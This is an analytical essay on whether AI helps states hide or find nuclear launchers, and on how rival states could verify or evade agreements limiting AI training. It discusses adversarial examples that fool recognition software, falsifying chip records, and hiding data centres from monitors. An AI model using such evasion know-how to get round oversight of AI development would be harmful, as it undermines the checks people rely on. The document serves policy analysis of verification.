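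Radar works through cloud and darkness but used to be far too expensive for constant coverage. In 2007 the US Congressional Budget Office estimated that 21 military radar satellites would cost at least $33 billion to design and build, and would image a given area at one-metre resolution only 20 to 40 per cent of the time. The Finnish company ICEYE now builds radar satellites for $5 million to $10 million each, but each covers roughly a hundredth of the area per orbit that one of those military satellites would have covered. The hundred or so needed to match that area would cost about $500 million to $1 billion, against about $1 billion for each extra military satellite in the 2007 estimate. The saving per square kilometre is much smaller than the price of a single satellite suggests, though a hundred small satellites would pass over more often.

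AI helps most directly with examining all these images. The US military began using algorithms to search drone footage in 2017, in Project Maven, and has since worked on software that looks for signs that North Korea is preparing to launch a missile.

Several analysts conclude that nuclear forces that rely on being hard to find are becoming more vulnerable. In *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (FPRI, 2020), the American strategist Paul Bracken argues that the United States and others are increasingly able to attack nuclear forces, even mobile ones. *More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin, 2025) quotes similar warnings from Rose Gottemoeller, the chief US negotiator of New START, and from the scholar James Johnson, who thinks AI could make the hunt "faster, cheaper, and more effective than before".

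Much of this case depends on fusion, which means combining records from several kinds of sensor. The Cipher Brief's *The Future of Intelligence Space Assets SAR Electro Optical and AI Fusion* argues that the host now has to defeat different sensors at once. In the model, fusion would lower *c*, which no number of extra optical images can do.

### How exposed are nuclear forces?

The best evidence that mobile forces have become vulnerable comes from two attacks in June 2025. Israel claims to have destroyed 120 missile launchers, about a third of Iran's force, according to *Is the Hunt Back On?*, an analysis from the American think tank CSIS. Ukraine hid small drones in cargo trucks and used them to attack 40 Russian aircraft, including nuclear-capable bombers.

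Neither attack shows what AI contributed. Israel had spent years infiltrating Iran's military and smuggling in drones, and Ukraine had planned its raid for 18 months. If Israel's figure is right, about two-thirds of Iran's launchers survived. A nuclear power could not accept that result in a first strike, because the surviving launchers could fire back.

CSIS also calculates how many Chinese mobile missiles would survive an American nuclear attack in the 2030s. Even if China had put them on high alert, at most 22 launchers would be left, with fewer than 30 working warheads. This is strong support for the side that looks only if the assumed detection chances are right, and the calculation takes those from a study published in 2020 without testing them. CSIS attributes the losses to China's particular mix of forces and does not conclude that all nuclear forces are vulnerable.

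The claim is weaker for submarines. According to Fetter and Sankaran, a fast submarine near the surface raises waves 10 to 20 centimetres high, which a radar satellite might detect if its operators already knew where to look. When the satellite scans a large area, its resolution is about ten times worse. A submarine moving at 5 knots at a depth of 100 metres leaves no detectable surface waves, so better software would find nothing in the radar image, though it might find something in sonar recordings or other data.

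Keir Lieber and Daryl Press have argued that nuclear forces are becoming exposed. Their evidence on submarines is how well the United States tracked Soviet boats during the Cold War. A review published by the International Security Studies Forum (ISSF) objects that this shows how vulnerable submarines once were but leaves uncertain how vulnerable they are today. It adds that readers could easily get an exaggerated impression of the danger to mobile launchers.

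### Geist's fog-of-war machines

In the 1990s, American generals predicted that they would soon be able to find and track anything that moved on the surface of the earth. More sensors and faster computers have not made this possible, and Edward Geist, a researcher at the American research organisation RAND, thinks the side that looks is likely to be disappointed again. He gives two reasons for the failure in his book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), and Lin sets them out in his review of the book.

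Geist's first reason is that the data may be false. A sensor may be faulty, or an enemy agent may have planted a report. To decide which data to ignore, an analyst needs a theory about the enemy's deceptions, but the data cannot confirm that theory because they may be part of the deception. German intelligence had plenty of reports about the 1944 invasion, but its theory that they came from independent agents was wrong.

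The other reason is that combining the data may take too much computing. Suppose Westland's satellites photograph a region several times in one night, and each photograph shows the same 20 lorries, any of which might carry a missile. To follow one of them, Westland has to match the lorries in the second photograph to those in the first. There are 20 × 19 × 18 × ... × 1, or about 2.4 billion billion, ways to pair them.

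Software can find the best pairing of two photographs without trying every possibility. For three or more, the problem is NP-hard, and no known method is guaranteed to be fast in every case. A third photograph rules out some false accounts of the night but makes the best account harder to compute. Geist argues that adding even a little data can increase the computing needed faster than anyone can supply it.

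Eastland could deliberately make the task harder. *Military Deception* (Geist and Blumenthal, 2019) proposed "fog of war machines", automated planners that would decide where to put decoys, what false radio traffic to send and how to arrange the real forces. Eastland could use one to mislead Westland, or just to produce scenes that neither people nor software can interpret. Wartime planners had to improvise this second, ambiguity-increasing kind of deception.

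Geist and Blumenthal's main argument that AI helps the side that hides is that this side has better data. Eastland knows where its launchers are and what they look like to every sensor it owns, so it can test a disguise against those sensors thousands of times before using it. Westland has to build its software from incomplete observations, some of which Eastland may have faked. They also suggest that Eastland could put artificial patterns into its genuine radio traffic, so that Westland never gets a clean example for comparison.

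Geist later made this a general theory of deterrence. According to Insight Turkey's review of his book, *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, he expects a "deception-dominant world" in which states protect themselves by impairing their rivals' view of the situation. One of his methods, "engineered multistability", is to make the evidence support several reasonable interpretations, none of which the rival can rule out.

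### Disguises that computers fall for

Some existing technology supports part of this argument. Fetter and Sankaran think generative AI could produce false radio transmissions that are hard to distinguish from real ones, and that a state could cheaply deploy hundreds of decoy transmitters for each genuine one. With 200 decoys for each of its 20 launchers, Eastland would have 4,000. If Westland's software wrongly flagged 10 per cent of them, it would raise 400 false alarms, and only about 4 per cent of its alarms would be right. For 69 per cent of its alarms to be right again, Westland would have to cut its error rate on decoys from 10 to 0.2 per cent.

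Eastland might not need to build decoys. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union worked on a mobile missile in a vehicle that looked exactly like a common lorry from outside. The hundreds of thousands of such lorries on Soviet roads would all have served as decoys. If the disguise were perfect, Westland could not pick out the missile vehicle in even the sharpest photograph. It would need another observable trace, such as radiation or unusual guards.

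Tiny, carefully chosen changes to an image can make recognition software misclassify it. The same change often fools different programs, so an attacker can develop it on a substitute without seeing the target program. In a 2020 paper that Fetter and Sankaran cite, researchers defeated 13 recently proposed defences against such changes.

This is much harder to do outdoors. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) studied attacks meant to hide objects from military software and judged many of them impractical because the attacker would have to know too much. Eastland can change the paint on a launcher, but it cannot choose the pixels in Westland's image, which also depend on the weather, the sun and the satellite's angle. Eastland could instead cover the launcher with a tarpaulin, which requires no knowledge of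 the software.

Recognition software can also fail when nobody is trying to deceive it. An experimental US Air Force program was trained to recognise missiles from images that showed a single missile at a slant. When testers gave it images of several missiles from almost directly above, it was correct about 25 per cent of the time but reported a success rate of 90 per cent. If Westland relied on a program like this one, about three in four of its accusations would be false. Recognition software has improved much since that test became public in 2021, but Westland would still need reliable examples of Eastland's launchers to find out whether its own program had the same fault.

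Armed forces are already preparing to deceive each other's software. *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025) reports that Chinese troops practise changing how vehicles look to cameras, radar and heat sensors so that an opponent's AI misidentifies them. The US Army is developing electronic decoys that would make its units appear only as ambiguous signals, according to Small Wars Journal (2025). *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (Tucker, 2026) reports that American officials expect AI to worsen an information environment that is already less transparent. These reports show that the side that hides is adapting, but not how well its methods work.

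### Lin's replies

Lin, a specialist in security and technology at Stanford, admires Geist's book but thinks the argument from computing has two gaps. NP-hardness describes the worst case, and most nights in Eastland may be much easier. If only five of the 20 lorries move, and they take different roads, the software can follow them without difficulty.

Geist might answer that Eastland chooses which case Westland's software has to analyse. A fog-of-war machine would look for the arrangements of lorries and decoys that the software handles worst. But it would have to predict which arrangements those are, and Eastland cannot easily check its predictions. The disagreement is therefore partly about how much a host can learn about its monitor's software. Research on substitute programs suggests that a host could learn quite a lot, but Zhang and colleagues found that the knowledge required was a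 serious obstacle.

Lin's other reply is that Westland may accept an approximate answer. For some problems, software can quickly find a solution guaranteed to score within a factor of, say, two of the best one. But a good score does not guarantee the right location. Suppose the best account of the night scores 100 and puts the missile in a forest. Another account that scores 98 but puts the missile in a depot 50 kilometres away is useless to a commander who wants to destroy it.

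Westland can do better if it has time to check. Even when the complete account is very hard to compute, one part of it may be easy to test. Westland can send an inspector or another satellite to the depot and, if the depot is empty, try the forest next.

Lin agrees with Geist on one important point. A state whose missiles are becoming easier to find will add decoys, jam sensors or change its routines rather than wait for its rival to find them. It can test these measures on its own forces. When radar exposed bombers, air forces responded with jamming, clouds of metal strips and low flying.

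### What RAND concluded

RAND returned to the question on 22 January 2026 with *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues, 2026). The report divides warfare into four contests, one of which is hiding versus finding. According to ScienceBlog's summary, *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, it concludes that AI will not remove the fog of war and may even make it worse.

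The report's fog-of-war machine would move swarms of decoys, schedule troop movements for when no satellite is overhead, and sometimes reveal real forces to increase the confusion. The argument is that fusing data is NP-hard, and that even a superintelligent AI cannot analyse information it does not have. A host with cheap decoys could therefore keep a much richer monitor uncertain.

This argument is theoretical. RAND calls the report a conceptual framework and a "preliminary assessment", and its best-known calculation, in which 950 cheap drones beat 300 better ones, concerns the separate contest between quantity and quality. Geist is also one of the report's seven authors, so it develops his argument but is not independent support for it. The point about missing information applies to both sides, since Eastland's deception planner does not know everything about Westland's sensors either.

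Few experiments test whether software can spot deception by a thinking opponent. *Predicting Enemy's Actions Improves Commander Decision-Making* (2016) describes a wargame in which one side attempted nine feints. An automated system identified four and the human staff identified three, a difference that could easily be luck. The game also had no hidden forces, so it tested whether the system could guess the purpose of movements that everyone could see.

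### Finding one launcher or finding them all

Most of this debate is about whether one state could destroy another's nuclear weapons before they were used, which is much harder than checking a treaty. Suppose Eastland has 20 mobile launchers and Westland has a 90 per cent chance of locating each. Westland's chance of locating all 20 at once is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent.

A treaty monitor may need only one undeclared launcher to prove a violation. If Eastland has hidden five, and Westland has a 20 per cent chance of finding each in a year, Westland has about a 67 per cent chance of finding at least one. This assumes that Eastland hides and disguises each launcher separately. If all five look like the same ordinary lorry, the chance may be little better than 20 per cent. Still, AI could make treaties easier to monitor even if Geist is right that it will not make a disarming strike possible.

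Peacetime rules can also make decoys less useful. In war, Eastland gains if Westland wastes missiles on dummies. Under a treaty, the two sides can agree to count anything that looks like a launcher as a launcher, much as SALT II counted a missile by its type regardless of what it carried. Eastland's 80 decoys would then count as 80 launchers toward its limit, and Westland would not have to tell them from the real ones. The rule would not help against a missile disguised as an ordinary lorry, because Westland could not count every lorry in Eastland.

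Agreed exposure goes further, because a host that opens its silos for satellites gives the monitor genuine examples for training its software. Morić and Korda's proposal would require the host to provide these examples, whereas Geist and Blumenthal assume that it will try to deny them to its rival.

Geist and Blumenthal are pessimistic about peacetime openness. They argue that even states that sincerely want to build trust could not rule out that the other was showing them a high-tech Potemkin village. This worry is reasonable for a site where the host runs every sensor. It is less convincing for a silo field that Westland can photograph whenever it likes, because a false front would have to look real from every angle, in every season and to every type of sensor.

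### Years of records

A monitor's records also become more useful as software improves. Westland can keep every image it takes and search them all again in 2031 with the software available then. Eastland's disguise today therefore has to defeat methods nobody has invented yet. Suppose the disguise has a 20 per cent chance of defeating everything Westland now has, and each year brings a 10 per cent chance of a new method that can detect it. After five years, *c* would have fallen to about 12 per cent.

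Every false signal that an automated deception planner sent would stay in Westland's archive, and a single recognisable pattern might expose them all. Global Fishing Watch found the false tracks of nearly 100 warships by searching its AIS data for one pattern. A planner that kept changing its methods would leave fewer patterns but have less chance to test each method.

Time also gives the monitor a chance to recover from mistakes. During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi missiles broke up as they fell, and the debris confused the American Patriot defence system, though Iraq had not planned this. Engineers had to change the software 11 times before the system could deal with the debris. Fetter and Sankaran point out that nobody would have time for such corrections in a nuclear war. But a treaty monitor that misread an image in March could correct its software by the summer and look again.

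Computing is a smaller obstacle too. Westland can take weeks over a calculation that a commander would have to finish in minutes, though extra weeks will not help with a problem that would take centuries. A silo also stays where it is, so Westland does not have to tell it apart from 19 others in each new photograph. Geist's argument from computing therefore applies much more to mobile launchers than to silos.

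### How many people have to know

AI might also change how many people Eastland needs to trust. Suppose 50 people know about a hidden launcher, and each has a 0.5 per cent chance per year of telling Westland. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody talks for ten years is 0.995⁵⁰⁰, or about 8 per cent. If automation cut the number of people to ten, that chance would rise to 61 per cent.

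These rates are only illustrations. A leak is also useless if Westland does not believe it, and in the small survey of wartime cases that Daniel and colleagues cite, recipients believed only one of five genuine leaks. If Westland believed genuine leaks at the same rate, Eastland's secret would again have about a 61 per cent chance of lasting, even if 50 people knew it. Software that helped Westland check an insider's story against old images might then be more useful than software that searched for launchers without a tip.

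An AI planner that designs cover stories removes only a few officers from the list. Robots might eventually replace some of the drivers and crane operators too, but nobody has shown a secret weapons programme that runs this way. Each computer that coordinates the deception would also hold a copy of the secret, which Westland could steal without recruiting anyone.

### When being found is dangerous

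Better detection could also make states less willing to be watched. Fetter and Sankaran expect satellites to make nuclear forces more predictable and treaties easier to check. But constant surveillance would threaten mobile launchers, and even seeing crews prepare to leave their bases might tempt a rival to strike first.

This sharpens Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security. In the earlier example, the two states could accept only inspections that gave Westland a 44 to 60 per cent chance of detecting a secret programme. If AI let Westland learn more about targets from the same visit, and the upper limit fell to 40 per cent, below the 44 per cent minimum, the two states could no longer agree on any inspection. If AI instead mainly helped Westland recognise a violation from a less revealing visit, agreement would become easier.

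Exposure also makes cheating more valuable. If better satellites convince Eastland that Westland can find all its declared launchers, a few hidden ones may be its only protection against a first strike. Suppose the gain from hiding them originally equalled the penalty for getting caught, and fear of a first strike triples the gain. The chance of detection that Westland needs to deter cheating then rises from 50 to 75 per cent.

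There is some evidence that governments think this way. CSIS reports that Chinese strategists are increasingly worried about the survival of their nuclear forces, and expects China to stay reluctant about arms control until it has caught up in quality as well as numbers. Horowitz (2026), in the Texas National Security Review, suggests that states confident they can strike back are also less likely to use AI in ways that speed up escalation, though he stresses that it is early to judge. Westland might therefore get a better agreement by leaving some of Eastland's forces, such as submarines at sea, safely hidden and searching mainly for new construction.

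### What anyone has measured

Each of these effects changes a quantity in the model, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

| Effect of AI and related technology | Change in the model | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap satellites and automated search allow more looks | *n* rises | Measured for satellites: Fetter and Sankaran give prices and visits per day |
| Software recognises launchers in single images | *p* rises | Measured in narrow tests, with large drops in unfamiliar conditions |
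| Fusion exposes disguises that fool one sensor | *c* falls | Conjecture about how far it falls |
| Fog-of-war machines design disguises for all sensors | *c* rises | Conjecture |
| Generated signals multiply decoys | More false alarms | Conjecture about cost and realism in the field |
| Altered objects fool recognition software | *p* falls | Measured in laboratories; Zhang and colleagues doubt many field uses |
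| Cheats dismiss true evidence as fake | *b* falls | Measured for politicians, not for governments |
| Exposed forces make a hidden reserve more valuable | *g* rises | Conjecture, with some support from Chinese writings |
| Automation reduces the number of insiders | Fewer leaks | Conjecture |

AI's best-measured effect may be one of its least important. In the original example, Westland misses the hidden launcher 23 per cent of the time. Doubling the looks from 30 to 60 lowers this only to 20 per cent, as does doubling the chance of detection per look. If fusion halved the chance of a failure common to all the looks, the figure would fall to 14 per cent. If a fog-of-war machine doubled that chance, the figure would rise to 43 per cent, and cheating would be worthwhile whenever the gain was more than about 1.4 times the loss from being caught.

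No public measurement seems to exist of how much AI raises or lowers the chance of a common failure. For a silo, fusion probably has the advantage, because Eastland has to disguise the digging, the traffic and the finished structure for years. Eastland may have the advantage with a missile in an ordinary lorry, since it can keep the lorry in a garage until it needs the missile.

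## Could rival states deceive each other about their AI development?

No agreement yet limits how rival states develop AI, but researchers have proposed several. Suppose Eastland and Westland consider agreeing not to train any very large AI model without first testing it for dangers, such as the ability to help terrorists make biological weapons. Either state could gain an economic or military lead by skipping the tests. If Westland can't check what Eastland is doing, it may refuse any limit, because its own restraint would put it behind without protecting it from Eastland's models.

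The proposals mostly focus on chips. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips running for months in a data centre. Chips are easier to account for than electricity, which has many other uses, or algorithms, which take up almost no space.

### Declared chips and hidden ones

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme in which Eastland would declare its large groups of AI chips and what it does with them. Westland would check that the declared uses are allowed under the rules and that there are no undeclared uses. A monitor given a list of missile silos likewise has to check that the list is correct and complete.

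Eastland could cheat on a declaration by describing a training run falsely, or by describing a forbidden run truthfully and hoping that Westland overlooks the violation. It could also do undeclared work on chips that Westland knows about or in a secret data centre.

A cheat needs only one of these four openings, so Baker and colleagues judge a regime by its weakest check. If Westland has a 90 per cent chance of catching each of the other kinds of cheating but only a 30 per cent chance of finding a hidden data centre, Eastland will hide a data centre, and the 90 per cent checks won't help. (This leaves out the possibility of cheating a little in several ways at once.)

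### Six layers of checks

Baker and colleagues propose six layers, each of which would cover all four kinds of cheating by itself.

One layer uses security features inside the AI chips. Each chip would keep a signed record of the code, data and model it worked with, so Eastland would have to falsify that record to hide what the chip did. The record would reveal more than any outside measurement. But the monitoring would rely on the chip itself, and Westland might not trust the company that made it. Researchers with small budgets have repeatedly defeated the hardware security of leading companies. Many hardware security flaws cannot be repaired after manufacture, and replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

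Network taps are separate devices that copy a sample of the data passing between chips. Eastland would need a false declaration that also matched this data. Engineers could add some taps to existing data centres, but tapping every connection would require redesigned hardware.

Analog sensors measure physical quantities such as power use. Westland would use these readings to estimate how much computing Eastland's chips had done, then check whether the declared work accounted for all of it. It would also rerun random parts of the declared work to see whether it got roughly the same results. To deceive Westland, Eastland would have to invent work consistent with both the power readings and the reruns. This layer is less precise than the others. With a 5 per cent margin of error on 100,000 chips, the work of 5,000 chips could go unaccounted for.

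The reruns would use Eastland's models and code, which Westland might want to steal, so they raise the conflict between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe. Baker and colleagues suggest doing the reruns on a small group of computers that Westland supplies and guards, in a building where Eastland controls what information leaves.

The remaining layers rely on people. A whistleblower programme would give Eastland's staff regular private contact with Westland's monitors, show them some of their employer's declarations and perhaps reward them for reporting a violation. Eastland would have to hide the truth from its staff or keep every one of them quiet. In interviews, the staff would have to tell a false story without contradicting one another. Westland's intelligence agencies could work without Eastland's permission, so Eastland would also have to keep its private messages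 and records from revealing the project.

Defeating one layer of monitoring does not necessarily defeat the next. Falsifying a chip's records does not change how much electricity the chip uses, and even if the power readings look plausible, an engineer could still reveal the deception. Tampering with a technical layer also requires people, which gives Eastland more potential whistleblowers.

But the layers are not fully independent. If they were, and each had a 50 per cent chance of exposing a violation, Eastland would escape all six about 1.6 per cent of the time. A small, loyal team could defeat all three layers that rely on people. Taps and sensors also share a weakness, since nobody can attach them to a chip whose location is unknown. If the three human layers succeed or fail together, and so do the three technical ones, Eastland's chance of escape rises to 25 per cent.

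Baker and colleagues conclude that states will probably be able to circumvent the technical layers until researchers and engineers make substantial progress. The human layers need much less preparation, but it is unclear how reliable they would be against a state that chooses and watches its staff carefully.

### A cheat with billions to spend

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) assume that the violator is a leading state that has physical access to the chips and may spend billions of dollars on defeating the checks. They therefore want checks that make a violation far harder, for example by making a forbidden training run take more than 100 times as long. Making a violation 30 per cent more expensive might deter a company, but it would not deter this kind of state.

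Baker and colleagues also plan for a determined state, and add that its chip designers, manufacturers and cloud companies might all help it cheat. In ordinary computer security, a customer can usually trust at least one of these companies.

Scher and Thiergart think physical access can often make up for missing technology. They wrote that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras right away, while secure chips that report their own location were at least two years off. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) suggest that if Westland can't establish what a group of chips is doing, Eastland can switch them off as a last resort, which is much easier to confirm. A complete halt might therefore be easier to verify than an agreement that forbids only some AI work, though both states would give up more.

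*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a machine-learning conference paper, proposes recording the data that enter and leave a whole group of chips instead of monitoring each chip. These records would give the monitor raw evidence about declared chips, but the paper does not cover hidden ones.

Rival governments do not seem to have tried any of these technical layers on each other. Baker and colleagues describe a pilot in which the UK's AI Security Institute used existing chip security features to run confidential safety tests with the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. All three wanted the pilot to work, so it is weak evidence about a host that wants to cheat.

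Testing the verification layers properly means letting outsiders attack them, but *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that research on verification could serve as a guide for evaders. Baker and colleagues suggest publishing some details for experts to test and keeping others secret.

### What satellites reveal at Horinger

Outsiders can already estimate the size of a large data centre without permission. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, describe how the research group Epoch AI did this for a site in Inner Mongolia owned by Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips.

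Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so a building's cooling equipment gives a rough idea of how much power its computers can use. Horinger has three zones of almost identical three-storey buildings. Those in the north zone have few cooling towers, so they probably don't contain powerful AI chips. In the other two zones, Epoch AI found four finished buildings with enough cooling for 286 megawatts of computing equipment.

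Satellite images also showed which buildings were running. One had what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower. Others had coloured "ghosts" around the cooling fans. These appear because a satellite records different colours at slightly different moments, and a moving blade changes position between them. By August, three of the four buildings were in use.

Epoch AI then used estimates of Huawei's sales to work out which chips were probably inside. It estimated that there were about 113,000, with the combined computing power of roughly 81,000 H100 chips from the American company Nvidia, a common unit of comparison. The 90 per cent confidence interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000. The central estimate is about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world.

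The images can also reveal construction before a site starts operating. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* dates the first land clearing to October 2023 and the first working building to June 2025, 20 months later.

But Huawei was not hiding the site, and its own documents and local announcements helped with the estimate. Analysts can misread a building even when nobody is trying to deceive them. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the cooling towers at a Google site in Nebraska suggested a capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, however, Epoch AI mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another and got 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

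Satellite images don't show what chips compute, so a data centre training a forbidden model can look the same from above as one answering customers' questions. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* lists Anthropic, Cursor and SpaceXAI as users of that site, but images of the cooling towers don't show which company is using which chips. Satellites can help Westland find a hidden data centre, but they do little to catch the other three kinds of cheating.

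On 3 December, Epoch AI estimated that its database of data centres covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range of 30 to 79 per cent. The database concentrates on the largest sites, so much of the rest may be in ordinary data centres that nobody has tried to hide.

### How a hidden AI project differs from a hidden weapons plant

A secret AI project can be small and look like an ordinary business. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that 10,000 H100s use about 10 megawatts and fit in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres. Its large cooling towers look odd on such a small building, so satellites can usually find it. In one test, image-recognition software found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like a hotel's or a supermarket's, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

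These limits assume that the host is not trying to hide the site. If it is, Koopmanschap and Barten think a monitor could not rule out a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. They caution that their 10,000-chip threshold rests on one analysis of public data, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

The number of chips a cheat needs is also falling. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability to about a third of the previous year's level. At that rate, matching a model that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 11,000 in two years and 3,700 in three, when satellites might no longer find the site. Baker and colleagues therefore do not expect verification to keep any particular ability out of reach forever. They want it to cover the newest models, so that states have time to prepare defences before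 others can build equally capable ones.

Large data centers are easier to detect from their power use than small ones. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) estimate that 100,000 H100s need 150 to 200 megawatts. But 5,000 need only about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. Scher and Thiergart expect developers to get better at splitting one training run between several sites. Factories, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also use a lot of power around the clock, so a monitor cannot identify an AI project from electricity records alone.

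Large training runs also need people on site. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or nearly eight a day. At the same rate per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would have about 47 a day, and technicians have to fix some of these faults by hand. This constant maintenance, along with the need for specialist suppliers, is why Teague and colleagues consider a data centre under the sea a less likely hiding place than one underground or in a disguised building on land.

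GPT-4's developers named 287 contributors, Llama 3's named 529 and Gemini's named 1,254, though these counts probably leave out many of the people who built and maintained the data centres. All three counts are far lower than the tens of thousands of people who worked on the Soviet biological weapons programme, which stayed largely secret for 17 years.

An AI project may also need to stay secret for much less time. If each insider again has a 0.5 per cent chance per year of telling Westland, the secret has about a 29 per cent chance of surviving a six-month training run if 500 people know it, and an 88 per cent chance if 50 do. Baker and colleagues expect automation to shrink the staff, though some managers, builders and maintenance workers would probably remain.

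Unlike a hidden silo, a training run is over in months, and the finished model is a file that Eastland can store almost anywhere. If the risk of discovery is again 2 per cent a month, a six-month run has an 89 per cent chance of staying secret. But if Eastland first has to spend 20 months constructing a building, as Huawei did at Horinger, the chance falls to 59 per cent. Eastland would also need many chips to use the model at scale, which would give Westland more time to notice.

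The supply chain is probably the best place to catch a hidden AI project. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on searches for secret data centres. Fewer than 20 factories make advanced AI chips, three companies make the fast memory they need, and one company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced circuits. Westland could compare the chips Eastland acquired with the chips it declared, as UN inspectors did with Iraq's growth medium.

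Public accounts of who owns the world's leading AI chips have a large gap. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That is enough for ten secret sites of 100,000 chips each, though poor records more likely explain most of the gap.

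Foreign invoices would be less useful to Westland if Eastland made its own chips, and Westland would then need access to Eastland's factories. Cottier and Bye estimate that Huawei had sold about 1.5 million of its two main AI chips by the end of March 2026. A shortage of fast memory still limits Huawei's output, but as Chinese production grows, Epoch AI expects Nvidia to go from having 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2026 to 11 times as much in 2028.

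Once a chip drops out of the records, it is hard to find again. Radiation can reveal a warhead at close range, but from a distance an AI chip looks like any other computer part. If Eastland and Westland tracked every new chip, they would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. Koopmanschap and Barten do not work out how two rivals would check each other's tracking. Checking would be hardest for chips that each state makes in its own factories.
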